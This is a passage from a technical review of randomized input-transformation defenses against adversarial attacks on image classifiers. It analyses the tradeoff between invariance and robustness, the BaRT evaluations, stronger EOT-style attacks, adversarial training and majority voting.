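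The best attack moves every input by the full ε towards the boundary, to the left for class +1 and to the right for class −1. This is equivalent to moving the boundary ε closer to each class:

accuracy under attack A = ½ [ Φ((k − ε)/s) + Φ((2 − k − ε)/s) ].

Moving an input towards the boundary never corrects a mistake, so every input classified correctly after the attack was also classified correctly before it. Conditional robust accuracy is therefore A/C. The same formulas cover the undefended classifier if σ = 0 and k = 1, because adding 1 to x and comparing the result with 1 is the same as comparing x with 0.

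### Four stages of the defense

Gao and colleagues set σ = 1 and ε = 1, so that s = √2. Without a defense, clean accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%. The attack moves the center of each class onto the boundary, so the classifier gets half of the inputs right. Conditional robust accuracy is 50/84.1, or 59.4%.

The defender now adds the noise but leaves the boundary at k = 0. Class −1 is now centered on the boundary and class +1 has moved away from it, so the classifier gets only 50% of class −1 right but 92.1% of class +1. Clean accuracy falls to the average of the two, 71.1%, while conditional robust accuracy rises to 70.4%.

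Next, the defender trains the classifier on transformed inputs. The transformed classes are centered at 0 and 2, so the best boundary is halfway between them, at k = 1. Clean accuracy recovers to 76.0%, and conditional robust accuracy falls to 65.8%.

Finally, the defender takes a majority vote over many draws. For a fixed x, the retrained classifier outputs +1 with probability Φ(x/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when x is positive. With enough draws, the vote therefore converges to sgn(x), the defender's original classifier, and both accuracies return to their starting values. Without the retraining, the vote would converge to sgn(x + 1).

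| Stage | Classifier | Rate of invariance | Clean accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | sgn(x) | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Defended | sgn(x + θ) | 75.0% | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Retrained | sgn(x + θ − 1) | 81.8% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Voted | vote over many draws of sgn(x + θ − 1) | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Gao and colleagues report the two accuracy columns. They define the rate of invariance but give no values for it, so the values here are calculated numerically from their definition.

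The appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper once gives the defended classifier's conditional robust accuracy as 67.7%, but the formula there gives 70.4%, the figure on the next page. The formula yields 67.7% if the defense adds exactly 1 and no noise, so the error probably comes from using the wrong normal distribution. This fixed shift alone raises conditional robust accuracy from 59.4% to 67.7%, which is about 8 of the 11 points that the defense gains, and the noise adds less than 3.

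The retraining stage also depends on the shift. If the noise averaged zero, k = 0 would already be the best boundary, so the defended and retrained classifiers would be the same, with a clean accuracy of 76.0%. The noise in real Gaussian-noise defenses averages zero, yet the networks behind them still need retraining, because a noisy photograph looks unlike anything in the original training set. The shift in the model represents that mismatch.

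The rate of invariance compares the retrained classifier on transformed inputs with the original classifier on untransformed ones. This is looser than the strict definition, which uses the same F on both sides. The retrained boundary at 1 compensates for the shift, so on untransformed inputs the retrained classifier, sgn(x − 1), is right only 73.9% of the time. In this model, the classifier learns to undo the average effect of the transformation rather than ignore it.

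### The theorem and its proof

Gao and colleagues' theorem states that, in this setting, robustness strictly decreases when the defended classifier gains invariance in order to preserve its accuracy. Robustness here means conditional robust accuracy. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The defense only adds θ to the input, and the classifier only compares the result with k.
- Training changes the invariance only by moving k.
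- The defender votes only after training, and over a large number of draws.
- σ = 1 and ε = 1.

The proof follows three quantities as k moves from 0 towards 1. The first is the rate of invariance, R(k) = Pr[F_θ(x) = F(x)]. Its slope in k is proportional to

e^(−k²/4) · erf(1 − k/2) − e^(−(k−2)²/4) · erf(k/2),

where erf is the error function, which increases steadily and is zero at zero. When k is between 0 and 1, both factors in the left-hand product are larger than their counterparts on the right, so the slope is positive. At k = 1 the two products are equal, and beyond it the slope is negative. Invariance therefore peaks at k = 1.

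Clean accuracy also peaks at k = 1. As the boundary moves right, the classifier correctly classifies more inputs from class −1 and fewer from class +1. Below k = 1, the boundary is closer to the center of class −1, where that class is denser, so the gains exceed the losses. Conditional robust accuracy instead has its minimum at k = 1, because its slope is proportional to e^k − e, which is negative below k = 1 and positive above it.

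Gao and colleagues argue that voting over many draws effectively reduces the variance of the noise. This is an approximation, because a vote counts labels and doesn't average the noise. In this model, though, voting and averaging both converge to sgn(x) as the number of draws grows when k = 1. Reducing σ raises clean accuracy and lowers conditional robust accuracy for any boundary between 0 and 2.

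The assumption about the boundary is more restrictive than it looks. Gao and colleagues' goal for future defenses is to be invariant on ordinary inputs and variable on altered ones. No classifier could do this in the Gaussian model, because an input from class +1 that an attacker has moved left by 1 lands among the ordinary inputs, and a classifier that sees only the number cannot tell that it was altered. Altered photographs may differ from ordinary ones in some detectable way, and the theorem doesn't rule out a defense that uses the difference.

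### The same model under the other measure

Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack for their model, but the formula for A gives it directly. With ε = 1,

A = ½ [ Φ((k − 1)/s) + Φ((1 − k)/s) ] = ½,

because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1 for any z. Accuracy under attack is exactly 50% for every boundary and every amount of noise. Undefended, defended, retrained and voted, the classifier answers the same share of attacked inputs correctly.

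The theorem's effect therefore comes entirely from the denominator. At ε = 1, conditional robust accuracy is 0.5/C, so it falls whenever clean accuracy C rises. The proof that robustness falls repeats the proof that accuracy rises, which is why the two slopes, proportional to e^k − e and e − e^k, have opposite signs.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into natural error, the share of inputs it gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share it gets wrong only under attack. In the Gaussian model at ε = 1, the total is always 50%. The undefended classifier has 15.9% natural error and 34.1% boundary error. Adding the defense changes these to 28.9% and 21.1%, and retraining changes them to 24.0% and 26.0%. The noise makes the classifier misclassify, even without an attack,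 some inputs that an attacker could have flipped. Conditional robust accuracy rises because it excludes those inputs.

This fits Gao and colleagues' view that the robustness of such defenses comes from their errors. The conditional measure is useful for their purpose because it separates harm done by the attacker from harm done by the defense, and much of the literature on attacks also excludes inputs that were already misclassified. But a reader who takes "robustness" to mean the number of correct answers under attack would misread the theorem, because at ε = 1 the classifier loses none of those answers when it regains its invariance.

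The answer depends on the budget, so the table applies both formulas with σ = 1 to the original budget, a smaller one and a larger one.

| Measure | ε | Undefended | Defended | Retrained | Voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0.5 | 69.1% | 60.9% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 1.5 | 30.9% | 39.1% | 36.2% | 30.9% |
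| Conditional robust accuracy | 0.5 | 82.2% | 85.7% | 83.9% | 82.2% |
| Conditional robust accuracy | 1 | 59.4% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Conditional robust accuracy | 1.5 | 36.7% | 55.1% | 47.6% | 36.7% |

Gao and colleagues state that their argument holds for any fixed ε. The conditional measure does move in the same direction at all three budgets, but accuracy under attack does not. At ε = 0.5, the defense lowers accuracy under attack by about 8 points, and retraining and voting recover the loss. The defender faces no tradeoff here, because each step towards invariance improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The defended classifier still ranks first on the conditional measure.

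At ε = 1.5 the noise helps by both measures, and retraining and voting remove the benefit. The tradeoff that the theorem seems to describe does occur here, with 13 points of clean accuracy lost for a gain of about 8 points under attack.

When ε is greater than 1, the attack pushes the center of each class past the boundary, so the undefended classifier is wrong more often than right. Noise helps by making its answers more random, which brings its accuracy closer to the 50% of a coin toss. No choice of k or σ raises it above 50%. A classifier that always answered +1 would score 50% under any attack, and its conditional robust accuracy would be 100%. In the Gaussian model, this constant classifier is more accurate under attack than the defended one wherever the defense helps.

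This last result probably doesn't carry over to photographs. The ordinary image networks in Gao and colleagues' experiments lose nearly all their accuracy under attack, which corresponds to a budget well above 1 in the model. But with 1,000 classes, random guessing is right only 0.1% of the time, so a noisy network that still gets 30% of attacked photographs right does far better than guessing.

### One draw before and after the attack

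Gao and colleagues make another assumption in calculating conditional robust accuracy, and it affects the comparison with the undefended classifier. They use the same θ to decide whether the classifier was right before the attack and whether it is still right afterwards. A deployed defense would draw a new θ each time, so the classifier may get an input right on one draw and wrong on the next, even without an attack.

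With independent draws and σ = ε = 1, conditional robust accuracy is 64.2% instead of 70.4% for the defended classifier, and 58.3% instead of 65.8% for the retrained one. Retraining still lowers the measure, as the theorem requires, but the retrained classifier now scores slightly below the undefended classifier's 59.4%. Voting, the last stage, would therefore raise conditional robust accuracy slightly, whereas under the theorem it falls. Accuracy under attack doesn't change, because it involves only one draw.

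Whether the draws are new matters mainly for defenses that use a single draw. With the 500 votes Gao and colleagues use in their image experiments, the answer is nearly the same each time.

### An attacker with nothing to guess

In the Gaussian model, the best perturbation is −ε for class +1 and +ε for class −1, whatever the value of θ. An attacker who knows the class therefore doesn't need a gradient, averaging over draws or knowledge of the noise. The designers of random defenses relied on the attacker's uncertainty about the next draw, which doesn't hinder the attack in this model.

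On images, the best perturbation usually depends on which random transformation the defense draws. A perturbation that fools a network on an upright penguin may do little when the defense rotates the image by 60 degrees. An attacker then has to find one perturbation that works on most draws, and it may be weaker than the best one for each draw. Random defenses could get some protection from this even if they made no additional mistakes on ordinary images. The Gaussian model excludes this possibility, so its conclusion that the protection consists of errors follows partly from its setup.

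Gao and colleagues can reply that their white-box attacker optimizes against the defended classifier's average behavior, but knowing the distribution of the draws doesn't guarantee that a single small change will work on most of them. Finding out whether such a change exists for a given network takes experiments on images.

### Models that are invariant to rotations and shifts

Other researchers have found a tradeoff between invariance and robustness in classifiers that have no defense. They apply the transformation only in training or build it into the network's design, and study whether a network that gives the same label to a rotated or shifted image is easier to attack. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from their own result, which concerns how much robustness a preprocessing defense adds to the network it protects.

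*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) gives the simplest example. One class contains a single image, a white dot on a gray background, and the other contains only the same image with the dot in black. If gray is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images are a Euclidean distance of 2 apart, and a linear classifier can separate them with the full margin of 2.

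Singla and colleagues prove that a linear classifier required to give the same label wherever the dot appears can use only the sum of the pixel values, because any other weighting would favor some positions over others. With d pixels, the margin shrinks to 2/√d, or about 0.07 for a 28 by 28 image. An attacker can fool the classifier by darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by slightly more than 1/784, which turns the sum negative but leaves the dot plainly white to a person.

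Neural networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues prove that a simple, infinitely wide convolutional network also has a linear boundary on this pair of images. Real convolutional networks trained on the pair became easier to fool at about the predicted rate as the images grew. A fully connected network, which has no built-in shift invariance, took a change of nearly 1 to fool at any image size.

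To test this on real data, they used handwritten digits to train networks that had the same number and size of filters but different amounts of wrap-around padding at the image edges. A network with no padding predicted the same label after a random shift 18% of the time, and one with the most padding did so 98% of the time. The more shift-invariant networks were less accurate under attack. This is better evidence than their comparisons between well-known architectures, which differ in many ways besides shift invariance.

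Kamath and colleagues studied rotations as well as shifts. They defined the rate of invariance as the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under a random transformation. Gao and colleagues adapted this measure to compare a defended classifier with an undefended one. As Kamath and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large rotations, invariance rose and the average distance from an image to the decision boundary shrank. Conversely, networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, became less invariant to rotation as the training attacks grew stronger.

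They also prove a limit on accuracy under attack in a simple statistical setting. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p and which rotation does not change, and many weak features, which rotation rearranges. The weak features together predict the label well, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a small change to the input. If a classifier labels at least a fraction 1 − η of randomly rotated inputs correctly, its accuracy under attack is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p. For p = 0.9 and 99% accuracy on rotated inputs, the limit is 89%, so the proof shows that a tradeoff exists but not that it must be large.

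The measured tradeoff is larger. The figures below are for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. For accuracy on rotated images, the rotations are random, up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On unrotated images | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| On randomly rotated images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
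| With rotations and attacks that grow during training | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adding rotations to the training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points. But if the attack turned no wrong answers into right ones, conditional robust accuracy is 56% for the network trained on unrotated images and 60% for the one trained on rotated images. By that measure, adding rotations would improve robustness, the opposite of the tradeoff that Kamath and colleagues report.

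The third row shows that part of the loss comes from how the network is trained. Kamath and colleagues' method starts with a network already trained on rotated images, then increases the range of rotations and the strength of the attack in steps. It did better on all three measures than ordinary adversarial training on rotated images, but its accuracy under attack was still lower than in the first row.

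Invariance can also make a network harder to attack. Singla and colleagues built artificial data from sine and cosine waves, with different frequencies in each class. Shifting such a wave gives another mixture of the same sine and cosine, so a classifier loses little by treating all shifts alike. On this data, an attacker needed an average change of 0.27 to fool the shift-invariant network, compared with 0.13 for the fully connected network. On data made of random vectors, where shifts do scramble the pattern, the attacker needed an average change of 0.03 for the shift-invariant network and 0.11 for the fully connected one. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that invariance reduces robustness when it shrinks the margin between the classes.

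*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses "invariance" in yet another sense, to mean that a network gives the same answer even though the image has changed enough that its correct label is different.

The tradeoff for undefended models could add to the one Gao and colleagues describe. Suppose a defender rotates every image at random and then trains the network on rotated images. The training makes the defended classifier behave more like an undefended one, and it may also make the network itself easier to attack. In the Gaussian model, full invariance restores the original 59.4% and the result can't fall below that, but a real network could end up less robust than the original undefended network. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to attack the retrained network again with the random rotation switched off.

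## Training on transformed images

In the one-dimensional model, training moves a single decision boundary. The corresponding step for an image network is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains an already trained network further on images transformed by the defense. Gao and colleagues call the result trained invariance. In their experiments, attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning, as their theorem predicts. But in the experiment with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning also greatly increased the number of images the network classified correctly under attack, because before fine-tuning it had classified almost nothing correctly.

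### What fine-tuning teaches a network

For each training image x with label y, the defender draws a new θ every time the image comes up, transforms the image, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Over many draws, this minimizes

E_θ [ L(f(t_θ(x)), y) ],

averaged over all the training images. The label y is the same for every draw. If a network labels one crop of the penguin photograph correctly and calls another crop a snowdrift, the second crop still adds to the loss. The loss is smallest when the network gives every crop the right label, so that F(t_θ(x)) = y for every θ. If the network also labels the original photograph correctly, then F(t_θ(x)) = F(x), which is the definition of invariance. For such an image, being accurate on every draw and being invariant are the same thing.

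This loss contains no attacked images, so it does not reward a network for ignoring the randomness on ordinary photographs while remaining sensitive to it on attacked ones, which would avoid the tradeoff. An attacked image differs from the original by at most 8/255 in each pixel value, usually much less than the blur or noise the network is learning to ignore, so this invariance probably carries over to the attacked image.

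Fine-tuning may also make the attack easier to compute. If a network treats all versions of an image alike, gradients from different draws should agree more, so the attacker needs to average fewer of them. Gao and colleagues plotted the perturbations that PGD produced for one ImageNet photograph on networks trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The perturbations were smoother for the networks trained on stronger noise, even when the attack used only one draw per step. The researchers infer that the training smooths the gradient and so removes the protection expected from the randomness. One photograph is little evidence, and although a smooth gradient makes a good attack easier to find, a small change may still not be enough to fool the network.

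### Before and after on ImageNette

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, because training on all of ImageNet would have taken too much computation. They took a ResNet-34, a 34-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it for 70 passes through about 8,500 ImageNette images. This baseline labelled 96.9% of 1,000 test images correctly. They then fine-tuned it for 30 more passes on images transformed by one version of the defense, so it was trained on about 30 random versions of each image. The fine-tuning took 15 minutes for Gaussian noise and three hours for the largest version of BaRT.

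Gao and colleagues' reduced BaRT uses at most six transformations: noise injection, two kinds of blur, a whirlpool-like swirl, a reduction in the number of colors, and the random removal of frequency components. The version with six is less random than the original in one respect, because it applies all six every time and randomizes only their order and strengths. They think it reasonable to extend their conclusions to the full defense, since they wanted to study its weaknesses rather than break it.

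The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It ran for 200 steps with one random draw per step and a budget of 8/255. The targeted version was meant to make the network label every image as a parachute, the last of the ten classes. The defended network labelled each image by a majority vote over 500 draws, before and after the attack.

Fine-tuning on BaRT's outputs raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The undefended network classifies 96.9% of images correctly, so the defended and undefended networks must agree on at least 87% of images. Gao and colleagues don't report the rate of invariance in these experiments, but infer that it rose because clean accuracy recovered.

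They also attacked the network repeatedly during the 30 passes and found that its robustness had already dropped significantly before it recovered most of its accuracy, so a defender couldn't stop the fine-tuning early and keep both. They offer this as evidence against a suggestion, from research on undefended networks, that one could gain robustness by removing only the invariance that isn't needed for accuracy. Defenses with as much randomness as BaRT seem to have little invariance of that kind to remove.

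Gao and colleagues varied σ from 0.10 to 0.50 for Gaussian noise. When σ was 0.3 or more, the targeted attack almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded far more often afterward. Fine-tuning reduces accuracy slightly on ten classes. Among the networks released with their code, accuracy is 96.31% without a defense, 94.65% after fine-tuning on BaRT's noise injection, and 92.36% after fine-tuning on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

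If an attack succeeds nearly every time against a network with 90% clean accuracy, the network classifies almost no attacked images correctly. The BaRT result is therefore bad for the defender on every measure of robustness. With Gaussian noise, the attack still fails on many images after fine-tuning, so the conclusion depends much more on which measure is used.

### Counting correct answers on CIFAR-10

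Gao and colleagues repeated the noise experiment on CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer network and a stronger attack. The attack ran PGD for 100 steps with 20 draws per step, or 2,000 gradients for each image, and its target label was always class 9, trucks. The table gives all of their results. The last two columns give a rough estimate of accuracy under attack, calculated by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed.

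| Noise σ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Rough accuracy under attack before | Rough accuracy under attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% | 11% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% | 15% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 12% | 58% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 10% | 50% |

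Gao and colleagues observe in the attack columns that the attack is nearly useless at the three higher noise levels while the network has what they call low invariance, and that it starts to work as the network recovers invariance.

The clean accuracy columns make this reading less alarming. With ten classes, a classifier that ignored the image would be right about 10% of the time. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each color value by sixteen times the attacker's budget, and a network not trained on such images classifies 12.3% of them correctly. The attack fails to make the network classify these images as trucks because the network hardly responds to the images.

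The 0.0% success rate also suggests that the network gives almost every noisy image the same label or one of a few labels, none of them "truck". If it were guessing at random, it would label about a tenth of the attacked images as trucks. Such a network is very invariant in one sense, because its label doesn't depend on the draw. Its rate of invariance is low only because that rate compares it with the undefended network, which labels the images sensibly. In the one-dimensional model, too, a classifier that always gave the same answer had a conditional robust accuracy of 100%.

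By the rough estimate in the last two columns, fine-tuning increased accuracy under attack at every noise level, including from 12% to 58% at σ = 0.5. The estimate is rough because the success rate of a targeted attack also counts images that the network had already misclassified. Subtracting the whole success rate from clean accuracy gives a more cautious figure, because it assumes that every successful attack ruined a correct answer. At σ = 0.5, this leaves 53% of images that the network classified correctly before the attack and did not classify as trucks after it. Before fine-tuning, accuracy under the same attack was at most 12.3%, unless the attack corrected some of the network's mistakes. At σ = 0.12, the cautious figure is 20.5%, below the 23.4% that the network started with, so the comparison there depends on the rough estimate.

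Neither figure counts the correctly classified images that the attack pushed into a wrong class other than its target. An untargeted attack would cause more of these errors, since any wrong label would do, so the true accuracy under attack could be well below 58%. It would have to fall below about 12% for fine-tuning to have left the network worse off.

If these defenses are robust because of their errors, as Gao and colleagues argue, the table shows that fine-tuning removes errors and that attacks succeed more often because there are more correct answers to attack. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes a noise defense worse, and a defender who cares about correct answers would choose the fine-tuned network in every row.

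### What a fixed attack leaves open

On ImageNette, the attack did not average over draws, partly to save computation and partly because Gao and colleagues wanted only to compare the same attack on two networks. But a fixed attack can succeed more often after fine-tuning either because the network is easier to fool or because the attack more easily finds perturbations that would also have fooled the network before. The attack probably missed more such perturbations before fine-tuning, when the draws disagree most. If a better attack had also succeeded against the BaRT network before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning would not have removed any real protection. The defender would be no better off, but the explanation would be a weak evaluation rather than a tradeoff.

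This objection doesn't affect the result after fine-tuning on BaRT, because the attack's success rate there is already near 100%. The low success rates before fine-tuning are less certain, and those on fine-tuned noise networks may also be too low. The size of any underestimate depends on how badly an ordinary attack can do against a random defense, and the best evidence on that comes from the re-evaluation of BaRT.

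### Why the first evaluation of BaRT misled

BaRT looked strong in its original evaluation. According to NVIDIA, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 57.1% of attacked images, 24 times better than earlier defenses. It also reported that targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. But the network had been fine-tuned on transformed images, so by Gao and colleagues' argument it should have had little protection left.

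Sitawarin and colleagues traced much of the apparent protection to how BaRT's designers computed the attack's gradients. Some of BaRT's transformations, such as rounding colors to a few levels, have no usable gradient because it is zero almost everywhere. The designers used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker trains a small neural network to imitate each transformation and takes the gradient through the imitation. They used BPDA even for transformations whose exact gradient was available.

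Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with 26 of its transformations, applied ten at a time, and trained a 50-layer network on the transformed images. They ran the same 40-step attack on ImageNette, with a budget of 16/255, using four ways of computing the gradient. "Identity" computes the gradient as if the transformation did nothing. "Combined" uses exact gradients where they exist and approximations elsewhere.

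| Defense | Clean accuracy | Imitation networks | Identity | Combined | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, 26 transformations | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% | not possible |
| BaRT, 21 differentiable transformations only | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | not needed | 26.1% |

The attack did worse with the imitation networks than when it ignored the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. The most concrete is that the networks' small filters let each output pixel depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, in an image 224 pixels wide. Cropping an image and enlarging it to full size moves pixels much further, so the networks can't learn to imitate that transformation. The designers also trained the networks on untouched images, whereas in the attack they receive images that other transformations have already altered. With ten transformations in sequence,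 one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

They recommend that designers of random defenses use only differentiable transformations, whose gradients can be computed exactly. This restriction made almost no difference to robustness in their test. Under the best attack, the restricted defense scored 26.1% and the full one scored 25.2%.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a competing defense, re-tested BaRT on two convolutional networks and two transformers. BaRT's accuracy fell close to zero under attacks adapted to it, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

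### A stronger attack on a tuned defense

BaRT's weakness could still have come from a poor choice of transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried to build the strongest defense of this type before attacking it. They collected 33 transformations and searched for the best settings with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to test. In each trial, they trained a network on part of the data and measured its accuracy under attack. A trial took almost an hour on one graphics processor, and a full search took about two days. The final defense for ImageNette applies random sequences of 14 transformations drawn from 18 types. It labels an image by averaging the network's probabilities over 20 randomly transformed copies.

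The usual EOT attack left this defense with 70.8% accuracy, compared with 89.0% on unmodified images. Sitawarin and colleagues then built an attack that reduced it to 6.3%. They reasoned that the attacker is doing stochastic optimization with noisy gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps is of the order of

1/T + s/√T,

where s measures how much the gradient varies between draws. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, but the formula suggests that an attacker gains by reducing s, and most of their changes do this.

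They began with the loss. Standard EOT computes the loss on each draw and averages the losses. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the gradient is largest on draws where the network is already badly wrong, so the average leans towards draws on which the attack has already won. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the network's raw scores over the draws and maximize

max over j ≠ y of F̄ⱼ − F̄_y,

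where F̄ⱼ is the average score of class j. This is the gap between the best wrong class and the right one, and every draw counts equally towards it.

The next change to the attack comes from research on transfer attacks, in which an attacker prepares an image on one network to fool another. A defense with random transformations is like a large collection of networks, and the attacker sees only a few of them at each step. In ResNets, the signal can pass through each block of layers or skip around it, and the attack gives more weight to the gradient that skips. This gradient transfers better between networks, and it varied less between random draws of the transformation.

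Finally, they replaced plain gradient steps with an optimizer that keeps several running averages of past gradients, each with a different decay rate. All three changes mattered. Accuracy was 23% with the new optimizer alone, and 51% with the new loss and the weighting of skipped gradients but no momentum. They also found that the attack improves if all the draws in one step use the same order of transformations. This reduced accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, even though it slightly biases the gradient.

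The attack's success leveled off only after more than a thousand steps, which may partly explain why the tuned defense had looked so strong. The search selected settings that held up against an attack of only 100 steps, so it may have favored defenses that slow an attacker over those that stop one.

Standard tools did even worse than EOT against this defense. AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, left the defense's accuracy at 85.5%. AutoAttack's mode for random defenses, which runs two versions of AutoPGD with 20 draws per step, left it at 88.6%, compared with 89.0% without an attack. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image once the network misclassifies it, and a random defense may misclassify an image because of a single unlucky draw. In contrast, *DRIFT* found that AutoAttack nearly eliminates BaRT's accuracy, but the two tests used different versions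 of the defense.

Gao and colleagues used AutoPGD for their ImageNette experiments and chose not to use momentum-based optimizers. They may have avoided the problem with stopping early, since they ran all 200 steps and judged the result by a vote. Even so, an attack of this type can leave a random defense's accuracy almost unchanged when a better attack would reduce it to 6%. The attack's low success rates before fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that the defense works.

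On CIFAR-10 the choice of attack mattered less. The tuned defense had 81.1% clean accuracy, 33.8% accuracy under EOT and 29.9% under the new attack. This makes it more likely that the fine-tuned noise networks in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table would keep much of their accuracy against a better attack, although the two defenses are different.

### Which transformations leave any protection

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained and attacked networks with only one group of transformations at a time, on ImageNette with a budget of 16/255 and a 200-step version of their attack.

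| Group | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 80.9% | 8.4% |
| Lossy compression | 83.6% | 3.6% |
| Geometric changes | 88.4% | 0.8% |
| Color changes | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Edge detection | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Stylization | 98.3% | 0.0% |

An ordinary network with no defense scored 95.4% on unmodified images in the tests. The network trained with blur, edge detection and stylization scored slightly higher but had no protection against the attack. These transformations come closest to the invariant case in the theory, because the network learned to handle them without losing clean accuracy and the attack was no weaker. Only the groups of transformations that lowered clean accuracy left the network with any accuracy under attack.

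Lower clean accuracy didn't always come with much more robustness. Geometric changes such as cropping and flipping lowered clean accuracy by seven points and left 0.8% of images correct under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues expect the remaining accuracies under attack to fall to zero as well if the attack runs longer. They also found on CIFAR-10 that longer sequences of transformations generally raise accuracy under attack and lower clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues warn that adding transformations doesn't always help, since one may weaken another. For instance, reducing the number of colors can remove part of the noise that a previous step added.

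### Adding adversarial training

Unlike fine-tuning on transformed images, adversarial training trains the network on attacked images. Gao and colleagues advise defenders to combine randomness with a method that is robust in its own right. Sitawarin and colleagues had already tried this by training their tuned defense on images from their own attack, shortened to 50 steps. The table compares this combination with random transformations alone and with two deterministic networks, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a version that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack.

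| Network | ImageNette clean | ImageNette under attack | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

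On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the random defense's accuracy under attack by 11 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The paper's abstract describes the combination as a large gain in robustness. But adversarial training without random transformations gave higher accuracy under attack, by 4 points in its standard form and almost 6 with TRADES, and both deterministic networks were also slightly more accurate on unmodified images. On ImageNette, the combination gained only 2 points and remained far behind the deterministic networks.

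The gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the adversarial training rather than the randomness, since adversarial training alone did better than the two combined. The true gap may be larger, because an attack on a random network is less likely to find the best perturbation.

Randomness also interferes with adversarial training. Against an ordinary network, a 10-step attack finds nearly the worst perturbation, so training on the resulting images works. Against the tuned ImageNette defense, a 50-step attack with the new loss and the weighting of skipped gradients, but without the new optimizer, reduced accuracy only from 89% to 80%. Adversarial training therefore mostly used images that were hardly adversarial. Sitawarin and colleagues think that a 1,000-step attack might make the training work, but it would take too much computation to try. They therefore tested randomness only with weak adversarial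 training, and a better training attack might still close the gap.

Random transformations alone reached 29.9% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network scored zero. The defended network differs from the ordinary one in three ways that might explain the gap. It trained on transformed images, averages its predictions over several copies of each image, and uses new random draws each time. The designers had emphasized the attackers' uncertainty about the next draw, which comes only from the third difference.

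*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of randomness in a Gaussian noise defense. Using a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images, Lucas and colleagues compared two versions of the defense under PGD. One drew new noise for each prediction, and the other reused a fixed set of noise patterns. The two versions were equally robust when the defense voted over about five or more noisy copies of the image. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining the network's predictions at many points near the image, which works just as well with fixed noise.

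They did not test Sitawarin and colleagues' mixture of transformations, so applying this result to the 29.9% is an extrapolation. A version of that defense with fixed draws would also be worth testing because the attacker's gradients would no longer vary between draws. Adversarial training might then need far fewer steps to produce images hard enough to learn from.

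## Voting over many draws

A vote over many draws hardly depends on which draws the defense took. This partly explains why Lucas and colleagues found that fixed noise worked as well as new noise.

### What the vote converges to

For a given image x, let

q_c(x) = Pr_θ[F(t_θ(x)) = c]

be the share of all possible draws on which the network answers c. This share is a fixed number. In a vote over n independent draws, the observed share of each class approaches q_c(x) as n grows, so the winner of the vote approaches

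G(x) = the class c with the largest q_c(x).

G contains no randomness, so a defender who could take unlimited draws would be running an ordinary deterministic classifier. An attacker who knows the distribution of θ can estimate G as well as the defender can.

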